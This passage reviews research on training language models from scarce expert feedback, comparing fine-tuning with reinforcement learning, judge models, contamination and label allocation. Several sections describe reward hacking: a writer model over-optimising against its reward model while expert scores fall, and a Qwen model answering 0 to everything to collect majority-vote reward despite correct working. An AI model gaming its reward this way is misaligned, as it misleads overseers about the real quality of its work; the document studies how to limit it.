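This happens because the researchers tested for each kind of learning differently. A learner passes the test for groups if verbs are closer to their own group than to the other, however small the distances are. It passes the test for individual verbs only if the distances within a group exceed a fixed size. A cautious learner's distances grow slowly, so it passes the first test long before the second. A learner that reacts strongly to each observation passes the second almost at once.

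The result undermines the argument that the order in which a model learns shows that it has learned a general rule. It also undermines the use of one counting program to represent all memorisers. It would equally undermine a claim that a judge must have learned a rule because it separated strong critiques from weak ones before it matched individual ratings. It doesn't show that GPT-2 only memorises. Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether group knowledge and individual knowledge are separate in a neural network, since learning how people use "give" includes learning what it shares with "sell".

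The value of *k* doesn't affect tests on new cases. After a verb it had never seen, the counting memoriser would give all 1,000 words the same probability, so a single held-out verb would be enough to show that it was memorising.

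## Does imitation lead to memorising and reinforcement learning to generalising?

How developers train a model may matter as much as the examples they give it. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) and concluded that SFT memorises while RL generalises. Two later teams argue that the comparison was unfair to SFT. The dispute matters when expertise is scarce, because SFT needs someone to supply answers for the model to imitate, while RL only needs a way to score the model's own attempts.

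### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model gets four cards and has to write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, the prompt gives them the values 11, 12 and 13. Suppose the cards are a king, a 2, a 5 and a 7. Under the training rule, 10 + 2 + 5 + 7 works. Under the new rule, that sum comes to 27, so the model needs a different formula, such as 13 × 2 + 5 − 7.

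In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It learns to answer with compass directions such as "west", but in the test it must answer with turns such as "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks come in a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules.

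| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes. If steps succeed independently, a model with 80.8 per cent accuracy completes a ten-step route 12 per cent of the time, and one with 91.8 per cent accuracy 42 per cent of the time. In the card game, RL gained only about 3 points and still failed on most hands. SFT did much worse, which is the more striking result.

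RL also did better when the rules stayed the same but the images changed. Training on black cards raised accuracy on red ones from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent with RL and lowered it to 13.7 per cent with SFT.

The "RL" in the title refers to SFT followed by RL. Without any SFT, the model's responses were so long and unfocused that the scoring program couldn't find the answers in them, and RL failed. With too much SFT, RL couldn't restore performance under the new rules. RL also helped much more when the model could retry after feedback from the scoring program. With one try per problem, it gained about half a point on the changed card rules, compared with 6 points with ten tries.

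### Why exploring might help

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, looked for an explanation in a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A small model has to find a route through a network of points. Under SFT, the model that fits best just reproduces the frequencies in its demonstrations:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{target},\text{current})=\frac{N(\text{target},\text{current},\text{next})}{\sum_k N(\text{target},\text{current},k)}$$

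*N* is the number of times a combination occurs. If four demonstrated routes to D pass through A, and three of them go to B next, the model at A will choose B 75 per cent of the time. If no route to D passes through A, the formula doesn't determine what the model does there. The demonstrations might include a route from A to C through B, and another from B to D through C. A person could join them to get from A to D, but a model can fit both perfectly without joining them.

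In RL, the model's own attempts to reach D may wander through A, and training reinforces the ones that arrive. The simplest kind of RL gives a reward *R* of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and minimises

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{attempts}}R\,\log P(\text{attempt})$$

Wrong attempts add nothing to this sum. If three of eight attempts succeed, the update is the same as an SFT update on those three. On this account, RL's advantage comes from the new examples the model finds by exploring, rather than from a different way of learning from them.

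The theory also predicts that, under this kind of RL, the model's answers keep getting less varied even after it has solved every training case. In the experiments, the model ended up with a single route for each pair of points, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. The experiments used one-layer models on networks of about 100 points, so the details may not carry over to large models. GRPO, the RL method used in both replies below, also makes below-average attempts less likely instead of ignoring them.

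### The instruction that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributed the failure to generalise to the training prompts. In the card game, every training prompt gave the face cards the same value, so a model gained nothing by reading that part of the prompt. The rules "count a king as 10" and "count a king as whatever the prompt specifies" fit the demonstrations equally well, just as "prefer red" and "prefer large" did for the robot arm.

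To check this, they gave trained models a prompt with new values but marked the answers by the old ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68 per cent, close to its 71 per cent with the usual prompt. When they marked the answers by the new values, it scored zero. The model could still play the game, but it no longer followed the rule in the prompt.

That doesn't show whether the model had learned arithmetic. With 13 ranks, there are only 1,820 different four-card hands, so the 10,000 training demonstrations probably covered nearly every hand likely to come up in an ordinary test.

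Lin and colleagues then tried two changes to the training data. They varied the values of the face cards between examples, stating them each time, and they replaced bare answers with worked reasoning. These are the results for the Llama model:

| Training | Face cards count as 10 | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
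| SFT, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT, both changes | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

With both varied prompts and worked reasoning, SFT beat RL on everything except five-card hands. But varied prompts alone barely helped on Chu and colleagues' own test, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. Those numbers never came up in training, so the model had to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the rule. Worked reasoning solved most of that problem, even with a fixed prompt.

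In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, varied prompts helped more than worked reasoning. When arbitrary symbols replaced the four movement commands, a Qwen model scored 0 per cent after SFT on answers alone, 22 per cent with worked reasoning, 84 per cent with varied prompts and 100 per cent with both. Training with RL gave 55 per cent.

This is good evidence that SFT on suitable data can generalise to new rules. It is weaker evidence that RL is unnecessary, because the worked reasoning came from a model that RL had already trained on the same task. The fixed prompt also can't explain why RL did better in the original experiment, since RL trained on a single rule there too. One likely reason is that RL reinforces answers the model already gives and so changes the model less. Lin and colleagues found some support for this when they penalised SFT for moving the model too far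 from its starting point. The model then handled new instructions better, though the penalty helped less than varied prompts did.

### Eight attempts against one

RL also tends to use more solutions per problem than SFT. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that RL may use eight attempts at each problem while SFT uses one correct solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks from other fields, such as science and planning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

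For SFT, they collected solutions from the RL-trained model and matched the amount of data to RL's in stages.

| What they matched | Solutions for SFT | Average score outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Problems, with one correct solution each | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| Only problems that RL solved at least once | 10,020 | Somewhat higher |
| Correct attempts | 39,623 | Slightly below RL |
| All attempts, including 98,641 wrong ones | 138,264 | 43.7 |

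SFT did as well as RL when given as many attempts. SFT on a mixture with 10 per cent of its solutions from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 44.4, about one standard error above RL's 43.8. The team didn't repeat the training runs, so this difference doesn't show that SFT was better. On a second Qwen model, RL scored 42.5 and SFT 42.1.

Most of the wrong solutions contained largely sound reasoning, which may explain why imitating them helped. A language model judged the intermediate steps to be correct or mostly correct in 91 per cent of a sample, and a second model did so in 82 per cent. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones made no clear difference.

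Hou and colleagues got lower scores when they trained repeatedly on fewer solutions with about the same total computation, so more computation doesn't explain the improvement. The source of the solutions also mattered, since training on the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone gave only 36.7. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can pass on what RL has found, but not that a developer could have skipped RL.

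Formatting may also account for some of the apparent difference in generalisation. With one solution per problem, nearly three quarters of the gap in average score between RL and SFT came from two closely related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10 per cent, but the model that imitated one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1 per cent. A model that scores so far below guessing is probably failing to put its answer in a form the marking program can read.

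### The 138 solution methods

Hou and colleagues suspected that larger sets help because they include a greater number of unusual ways to solve problems. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, then merged the labels into a list of 138 methods, including parity arguments, the pigeonhole principle and proof by contradiction. A few were very common and many were rare.

A method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. The attempts from RL covered 137 methods, the set with eight solutions per problem covered 132, and the set with one covered 101. Part of the rise from 101 to 132 is automatic. If the mix of methods stays the same, a method that appears 20 times in the smaller set will appear about 160 times in a set eight times as large, which puts it over the threshold.

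In a more informative test, the team trained a model only on solutions that used the more common methods, which accounted for 80 per cent of all uses. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods in 455 solutions, of which 40 were correct. A model trained with the rare methods included used them in 550 solutions, of which 108 were correct. So the training affected which methods the model used and how well it used them.

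But the effect on the overall score is probably small, because MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and 68 more correct solutions would add little more than half a point. Rare methods may also help in ways this count doesn't include, but the evidence doesn't show that they account for most of the 5 points SFT gained from more data.

### What the theorem proves

The same paper supports its account with a theorem about a very simple model. Each question has *K* correct answers, and each answer goes with a different clue in the question. The main assumptions are these:

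- Pretraining has already taught the model which answer goes with which clue. Fine-tuning only has to teach it to attend to the clues.
- In the SFT data, one answer to each question is common and the others are rare.
- RL maximises the total probability of all the correct answers, which it calculates exactly instead of estimating from attempts.
- Training takes a single step, and *K* is large.

On ordinary questions, which contain many clues, both methods almost always give a correct answer. The out-of-distribution questions contain only one kind of clue, so only one answer is right. RL's error on these is at most on the order of 1/*K*³, whichever clue appears. SFT does equally well if the right answer made up at least 1/log *K* of the training answers to that question. If its share was 1/*K* or less, SFT gives the right answer a probability of at most one half.

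For example, if *K* = 100, these thresholds are about 22 per cent and 1 per cent. The theorem does not cover the range between them.

This fits the experiments less well than Hou and colleagues suggest. The thresholds apply to an answer's share of the data, and collecting eight times as many solutions from the same source barely changes that share. At most four answers can each have a 22 per cent share, so the guarantee for SFT could never cover all 100. RL's success also follows partly from the assumptions, because exact calculation amounts to perfect exploration. Wang and colleagues analysed RL that learns from sampled attempts and found that variety shrinks.

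### Which part belongs to the method?

The failure to follow a changed rule comes mostly from the training data. Lin and colleagues removed most of it by using varied prompts and worked reasoning, without changing the training method. Much of the gap between SFT and RL on other kinds of problem also seems to come from the number and source of the solutions, since SFT closed the gap when it was trained on attempts generated during RL.

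The ability to produce those attempts is specific to RL. The model writes them itself, so they suit what it can already do, and a scoring program can sort thousands of them without an expert. RL also seems to disturb the model's other abilities less than SFT does. "SFT memorises" is therefore wrong as a general rule, but a developer who runs ordinary SFT on a few uniform demonstrations should still expect something like Chu and colleagues' result. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that RL consistently beat SFT in legal translation, and cites a medical study where RL scored 8 points higher on out-of-distribution questions.

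Short training can make SFT seem to generalise worse than it does. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on worked mathematics and found that scores in other fields often fell at first, then rose above their starting level. With the number of training steps fixed, training eight times on 2,500 examples gave 59.9 per cent on a graduate-level science test, while training once on 20,000 examples gave 46.8 per cent. Training eight times on all 20,000, in larger batches, gave 63.3 per cent. This is encouraging for small sets of expert examples, because repeating the data needs no new labels. However, weaker models gained much less, training on poor solutions hurt performance, and the trained models became more willing to answer harmful requests.

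### When each demonstration costs an expert's time

Matching RL's data by hand would be prohibitively expensive. At the $33 to $100 estimated earlier for a single rating, 39,623 correct solutions would cost $1.3 million to $4 million, and probably more, because writing a solution takes longer than rating one. It makes more sense for the model to write the attempts and for experts to supply what is needed to score them.

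How well this works depends on the task. For a judge model, one expert rating can score any number of attempts, because a program can compare each of the judge's ratings with the expert's. Eight attempts at each of 343 rated critiques would give RL 2,744 scored attempts without any new labels. The next section describes RL from as few as eight examples. The reward depends only on the rating, not on the judge's reasoning, so a lucky guess on a ten-point scale gets the same reward as a sound judgement. A model that writes critiques is harder to train, because each new critique needs its own rating, either from an expert or from a reward model that training may over-optimise.

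A few demonstrations are still useful. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT followed by RL as a strong approach, and cites evidence that RL works better when it starts from an early stage of SFT than from a late one. This fits what Chu and colleagues found when they tried and failed to use RL to rescue a model after too much SFT.

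Models may also be able to learn more from each demonstration. Ordinary SFT treats the expert's exact next word as the only right one, even where another would do. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) give one copy of the model the expert's full answer and record the probability it assigns to each possible next word. They then train a second copy, which sees only the question, to match those probabilities. This gave better accuracy on new tasks than SFT and usually did less damage to the model's general abilities.

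Developers can vary the instructions with little extra work and no new expert ratings. The argument dataset has seven ratings for each critique, so the same critique can appear with seven different instructions. Critique A of the argument about Aunt Dahlia scores 1 for centrality and 0 for strength, so a judge that ignores the instruction can't get both right. A developer can also reverse the scale and convert the expert's numbers automatically. Leaving one of these instructions out of training would then test whether the judge follows the rule it is given.

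## How much can a model learn from a few expert judgements?

The conceptual-reasoning judge discussed earlier comes closest to showing how much a model can learn from a few expert judgements, because it was trained on only a few hundred expert ratings. The same team built the argument dataset and trained the judge. Epoch AI identifies the team as a group at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

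### A judge trained on 343 critiques

The dataset has many ratings but few written comments, so the team needed a way to train on ratings alone, which *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes. The team prompted Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, for a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The model gives each digit a probability, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by those probabilities. For example, if it gives 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, the rating is 7.

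Training on that average alone would have let the model cheat. It could match a middling rating by putting half of the probability on 0 and half on 9. The team instead trained the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating μ:

$$q_d\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *d* is a digit and σ sets the width of the curve. If σ is 1 and the expert's rating is 5, the target is about 40 per cent on 5, 24 per cent each on 4 and 6, and 5 per cent each on 3 and 7. The loss for a near miss is then small, which is sensible when experts differ slightly.

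The team measured success with a ranking error that Cooper and colleagues had defined for the dataset. It compares every pair of critiques of the same position. A pair scores zero if the judge puts the two in the expert's order, and otherwise scores the difference between the expert's ratings. If the expert rates three critiques 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, and the judge reverses only the last two, the error is 0.3 divided by three pairs, or 0.1. Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 version of the dataset.

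In a small test before fine-tuning, Qwen's error was 0.108 when it gave only a digit and 0.100 when it reasoned first, so skipping the reasoning made it only slightly less accurate. Fine-tuning with three passes through the training critiques then improved its performance on held-out critiques in all five train-test splits. The fine-tuned Qwen closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

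Three training passes were too few. On one split, the team set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation and then trained for twelve passes.

| Training | Critiques trained on | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 passes | 343 | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 passes | 262 | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Between three and twelve passes, the judge's fit to its training ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its held-out error fell by more than half, even though the longer run used fewer critiques. On the traditional view of overfitting, such a close fit should have been a bad sign. The team tried this on only one split, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

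### Did it learn to judge arguments or to spot machine writing?

Most of the gain was on weak critiques, especially those written by language models. One test split included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen rated these 0.72 on average and gave 29 per cent of them 0.9 or above. It gave 10 per cent of the 42 equally weak human-written critiques 0.9 or above. After training, it rated none of the 100 that highly.

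One explanation is that Qwen rated fluent, confident prose too highly and training corrected this. Another is that the team selected model-written critiques partly because judge models had overrated them. In either case, the judge may have just learned to use style as a shortcut.

The team tested this by rewriting the critiques and translating them into Mandarin. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model on the rewrites, so the improvement doesn't depend on exact wording. In Mandarin, it did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. This may be partly because training stopped early, since on the split with twelve passes, the error fell almost as far in Mandarin as in English.

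The team acknowledges that a judge could still be using superficial cues that survive a paraphrase. For example, it might mark down critiques that raise a stock objection, whether or not the objection works. A further test, which would need no new ratings, would be to calculate the ranking error separately for pairs in which models wrote both critiques and pairs in which people wrote both. Recognising whether a model or a person wrote a critique doesn't help to rank such a pair. If the judge still improved on both kinds of pair, it would seem much less likely that it had only learned to tell model-written critiques from human-written ones.

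### Training against a judge

The team hopes judges like this one can serve as reward models for the arguments a language model writes. It expects reward hacking to be a major problem, where the model would find ways to raise its scores without reasoning any better.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to limit this with little expert feedback. They had one model, Qwen3-8B, write short stories of about 1,000 words, and another, Claude Haiku 4.5, write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Each model's reward model started as a copy of the model itself. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed critique and a score out of 100. Training repeated four steps:

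1. Train the writer with RL against the reward model.
2. Stop before the expert's opinion of the writing falls much, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Collect the expert's comments on the writer's latest outputs.
4. Use these comments to update the reward model.

The second step is there to limit over-optimisation. Since RL favours outputs that the reward model scores above average, a small step changes the expert's average score by roughly

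$$\Delta J\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,(R_{\text{model}}-\bar R_{\text{model}})\big]$$

where η is the size of the step and the bar marks an average over several outputs for the same prompt. These invented scores for four stories show how the sign can change:

| | Expert | Reward model | Change in the expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 45, 50, 65, 70 | +112.5η |
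| Late in training | 70, 65, 60, 55 | 80, 85, 90, 95 | −31.25η |

Early on, the reward model's scores roughly agree with the expert's, so training improves the stories. Later the writer learns to produce something that only the reward model scores highly, perhaps an ornate style, and more training makes the stories worse while the reward keeps rising. In the experiments, this happened within a few hundred steps when the reward model had no feedback from the expert. The formula often predicted an improvement when the expert's scores were already falling.

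### How much performance, from how many comments?

Ye and Benton measured success against a writer trained directly on the expert's scores, which took up to about 100,000 scored outputs. That raised the expert's average by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Their measure is the share of this improvement that a cheaper method achieves:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score reached}-\text{starting score}}{\text{best score}-\text{starting score}}$$

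| How the reward model used the expert's feedback | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| As a written rubric in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on less feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

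Rubrics were cheap, but for the plans they did no better than giving the reward model no feedback at all. Fine-tuning worked much better. It reduced the amount of expert feedback needed, but even the smallest runs started with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 at each update. At the earlier estimate of $33 to $100 per rating, 3,000 ratings would cost $99,000 to $300,000, and written critiques would cost more. In the story task, fine-tuning on very small amounts of feedback at first made the reward model agree less with the expert.

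The timing of the feedback mattered too. Ye and Benton took reward models from different rounds and used each to train a new writer from scratch. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full improvement, but the one from the first round didn't, because it had been trained only on the untrained writer's stories. Commenting on everything at the start would therefore be a poor use of an expert's time. However, choosing outputs at random for the expert to comment on worked as well as cleverer selection.

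### Why comments beat scores

When Ye and Benton trained the story reward model on scores alone, the writer model over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update, even though training started with 20,000 scored stories. A reward model trained only on written comments, starting with 3,000 stories, recovered about 80 per cent of the improvement. It did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

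A likely reason is that a score of 40 may have many explanations, such as a plot that doesn't make sense or a story full of clichés. In a comment, the expert names the problem, which eliminates more wrong rules than the score alone, as stated reasons did with the red and blue boxes.

But the comparison is confounded, because the reward models trained on comments wrote a critique before giving a score, while the one trained on scores gave only a number. Some of the difference could come from this reasoning rather than from the comments. The conceptual-reasoning judge also gives only a number, so under either explanation it may be easy to over-optimise against, even if it ranks critiques well when they weren't written to get a high score from it.

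Human experts might also be less useful than the stand-in, because their standards may differ more and be harder to put into words. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks.

### Eight maths problems

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used RL on as few as eight problems. These were mathematics, science and graph puzzles with checkable answers, so the results are more informative about scarcity than about expert judgement.

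Eight answers can supply a lot of training. Each of the 496 training steps used 64 prompts, with each of the eight problems appearing eight times. The model made eight attempts at each prompt, for a total of about 254,000 scored attempts. The experiment also needed more than eight labels, because the team first selected problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, which required knowing the correct answer to every candidate problem.

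The results depended on how quickly the training reward stopped rising, which the paper calls saturation. If *r*ₜ is the average reward at step *t*, the saturation step is the first one at which it reaches 99 per cent of its maximum:

$$t_{\text{sat}}=\min\{t: r_t\ge 0.99\,r_{\max}\}$$

The table shows two models trained on eight maths problems. The gains are in percentage points, measured up to the saturation step.

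| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 | AMC | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | +29.7 | +18.7 | +14.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | +10.8 | +8.8 | +7.4 |

MATH-500 and AMC are school competition problems, and Minerva Math is undergraduate science and mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has had a lot of extra pretraining on mathematics. At its saturation step, a run with 2,048 training problems did no better than the run with eight. Llama reached its maximum reward much sooner, and its scores on these tests then stopped improving. It needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

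Experiments with wrong labels suggest that Llama was memorising. The team replaced the correct answers to some of 2,048 training problems with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen kept most of its gains in mathematics even when 70 per cent of the answers were wrong. Llama's test scores suffered once half the answers were wrong, but its training reward hardly changed, so it was learning the wrong answers almost as easily as the right ones.

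### Reasoning that supports its answer

Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so repeating the same approach doesn't explain why it stopped improving. In mathematics, it lacked faithful reasoning, which Rahman and colleagues define as reasoning whose steps logically support the final answer. If a model correctly works out that a triangle's area is 12 and then answers 15, its reasoning is unfaithful, even if 15 is the stored answer. Many of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't lead to them.

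Faithfulness alone was a weaker predictor in the other two fields. In science, nearly all of the models' reasoning was faithful, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar rates of faithful reasoning. The variety of a model's faithful answers did match the results in all three fields, but Rahman and colleagues tested so few models and fields that this may be a coincidence. A language model also did the labelling, although two other models largely agreed with it on a small sample.

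Saturation is easier to use, because anyone running RL can watch the training reward without buying labels. The warning sign is a reward that reaches its maximum very early while held-out scores stay flat, though a high reward isn't bad in itself.

In another experiment, a majority vote among the model's own attempts replaced the correct answers. One Qwen model learned to answer 0 to everything. In a chemistry problem, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sugar were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer and got full reward because all its attempts gave the same answer.

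### Had Qwen already seen the test?

The Qwen results have a serious problem, because the models appear to have memorised many of the MATH-500 test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6 per cent of the time and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which asks for how many such *n* the number 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and answered it correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not correctly complete the wording of any problem from a benchmark released after the model.

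This could explain the earlier finding that Qwen's score on MATH-500 rises even when RL rewards its answers at random. Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards only help Qwen recall answers it has memorised. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random ones produced no reliable gain.

Some of Qwen's improvement may come from learning to handle a chat format rather than from better mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that, before RL, the Qwen models did much worse when the question came in this format. Much of Qwen-Math's apparent gain from RL only brought it back to the level it had reached without the format. Rahman and colleagues also used a chat-style prompt, so their 29.7-point gain probably includes some of this effect.

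Contamination is a weaker explanation for the other results. When given 60 per cent of a Minerva Math problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest only 0.37 per cent of the time, yet the smaller Qwen-Math model gained 14.3 points on that benchmark after training on eight problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also points out that the known contamination in Qwen-Math is in test sets such as MATH-500. There is no comparable evidence that the model had memorised the problems used for training.

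### Giving Llama a similar background

Rahman and colleagues' best reply to the charge of contamination is an experiment on Llama, although they designed it to find out why Llama failed. They continued pretraining the base version of Llama3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems, using either full worked reasoning or only the final solutions. Finally, they ran RL on eight problems.

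| Preparation before RL | Result of RL on eight problems |
|---|---|
| Final solutions only | Flat or worse |
| Extra pretraining, then final solutions only | No substantial gain |
| Worked reasoning | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining, then worked reasoning | Largest gain |

A model family with little sign of contamination could therefore learn from eight problems after suitable preparation. The preparation also made its reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation. The team doesn't report checking the added text for test problems, so the text may have introduced some contamination. But the model that was given the same text and only final solutions didn't improve much, which is hard to explain if memorised test answers caused the gains.

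The experiment also shows that the eight problems worked because the model had already seen tens of thousands of worked solutions. Nobody has an equivalent collection for most kinds of expert judgement, unless ordinary pretraining text can serve as one.

### New ability, or one that was already there?

These results may mean that a few expert judgements teach a model something new, or that they bring out an ability it acquired in pretraining but didn't use. Researchers call the second process elicitation. The LIMA hypothesis mentioned earlier was a 2023 version of this second explanation, based on good results from only 1,000 chosen examples.

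The best evidence for elicitation comes from training with no useful feedback. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model, OLMo-2, with random rewards and tested it on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have memorised. One experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The model started at 20.5 per cent on the test, and the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the model must already have had the ability.

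Mao and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its original training. Two versions each scored 3.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic, but after the same RL with correct rewards, the best runs reached 8.5 per cent for one and 55 per cent for the other. A model's current score can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will improve with a little feedback.

These results are from the best runs, and the averages were much lower. In a third experiment, one version gained up to 66.5 points from random rewards, but only 4.5 on average over 16 runs. Someone also has to know the correct answers to pick out the best run. So random rewards can't reliably replace expert feedback, and correct rewards clearly helped on Wu and colleagues' fresh arithmetic problems.

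Elicitation probably explains most of what the conceptual-reasoning judge learned. The team concludes that models are under-elicited on this kind of reasoning. The transfer to Mandarin fits this explanation, because a few hundred English critiques could hardly have taught the judge to assess arguments in another language. Cooper and colleagues also found that prompting a model with examples made it reason more carefully and avoid some of its mistakes, without any training. This supports the earlier assumption that the ratings mainly taught the judge its experts' standard, such as how harshly to mark a fluent critique that misses the point.

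Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) suggests that an expert's standard can be hard to convey in a prompt. Researchers at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, ran the study using Tinker, a training service that Thinking Machines sells, so both companies had an interest in a good result. They tested models on six routine tasks, such as deciding whether a news article mattered to a senior investor. Leading models got about 50 per cent right with a simple prompt and around 75 per cent with expert-written instructions. The best of them reached 78.2 per cent, while a fine-tuned Qwen model reached 84.7 per cent, making about 30 per cent fewer mistakes.

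The jump from 50 to 75 per cent is elicitation, since instructions don't change the model. The last few points needed training, perhaps because the investors couldn't fully explain their own decisions. However, the study is weak evidence about how much a model can learn from a few hundred expert labels. Non-experts supplied most of the original labels and experts re-examined the disputed ones, but the study doesn't report how many labels the experts supplied.

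Several experiments could distinguish between the two readings for the judge. The easiest is to shuffle the ratings among the 343 critiques and train again. Any improvement that remains must come from something other than the experts' judgement of particular critiques, such as getting used to the ten-point scale. Another is to put the rubric and a few dozen rated examples in the original model's prompt. If that closes most of the gap with the trained model, the original model already had the ability.

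Neither would show whether ratings can teach a standard that pretraining didn't contain. To test this, the experts could invent a standard, such as halving the score of any critique that attacks a position's first premise. Once somebody had marked which critiques do this, a program could adjust the existing ratings. If a judge trained on the new scores, but never shown the rule in words, also halved the scores of the right held-out critiques, a few hundred ratings would have taught it a standard it couldn't have recalled from pretraining.

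## Why can labelling mostly common cases make a system brittle?

A system trained mostly on common kinds of cases may fail on all the others. When experts can label only a few hundred cases, choosing the common kinds seems sensible because they make up most of the system's work. A held-out test with the same mix contains few rare cases, so the system can still score well even if it fails on them. How badly it fails depends on whether the model only memorises its training cases or learns something that carries over to other kinds.

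### A thousand kinds of case, 300 labels

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of case, and their frequency falls as one over their rank. The second commonest kind is half as frequent as the commonest, and the hundredth is a hundredth as frequent. The *k* commonest kinds make up this share of all cases:

$$\text{share}(k)=\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k}{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{1000}}$$

The most common kind makes up 13 per cent of cases, and the 30 most common make up 3.99/7.49, or about 53 per cent. A team has 300 labels and a model that only memorises. The model gives the right answer for any kind with at least one label and no answer for the rest.

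| How the team spends 300 labels | Kinds covered | Correct, usual mix | Correct, all kinds equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on each of the 30 commonest kinds | 30 | 53% | 3% |
| On cases drawn at random | about 146 | 64% | 15% |
| One on each of the 300 commonest kinds | 300 | 84% | 30% |

Random sampling covers so few kinds because about 40 of the labels go to the most common kind. If the mix of kinds changes, every plan does worse, but the first fails almost completely.

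A second label on the same kind of case helps this model only if labels can be wrong. Suppose the labels are yes or no, experts get one in five wrong, and the model follows the majority label for each kind, choosing at random if there is a tie. It is then right 80 per cent of the time about a kind with one label and 98 per cent about a kind with ten.

| Plan, with one label in five wrong | Usual mix | All kinds equal | Usual mix, with guessing | All kinds equal, with guessing |
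|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten on each of 30 kinds | 52% | 3% | 76% | 51% |
| Random | 59% | 12% | 77% | 55% |
| One on each of 300 kinds | 67% | 24% | 75% | 59% |

If an unanswered case counts as a failure, spreading the labels is still best. If the model can guess on unfamiliar kinds of case and is right half the time, the three plans do about equally well on the usual mix of cases, and spreading the labels helps only if that mix changes.

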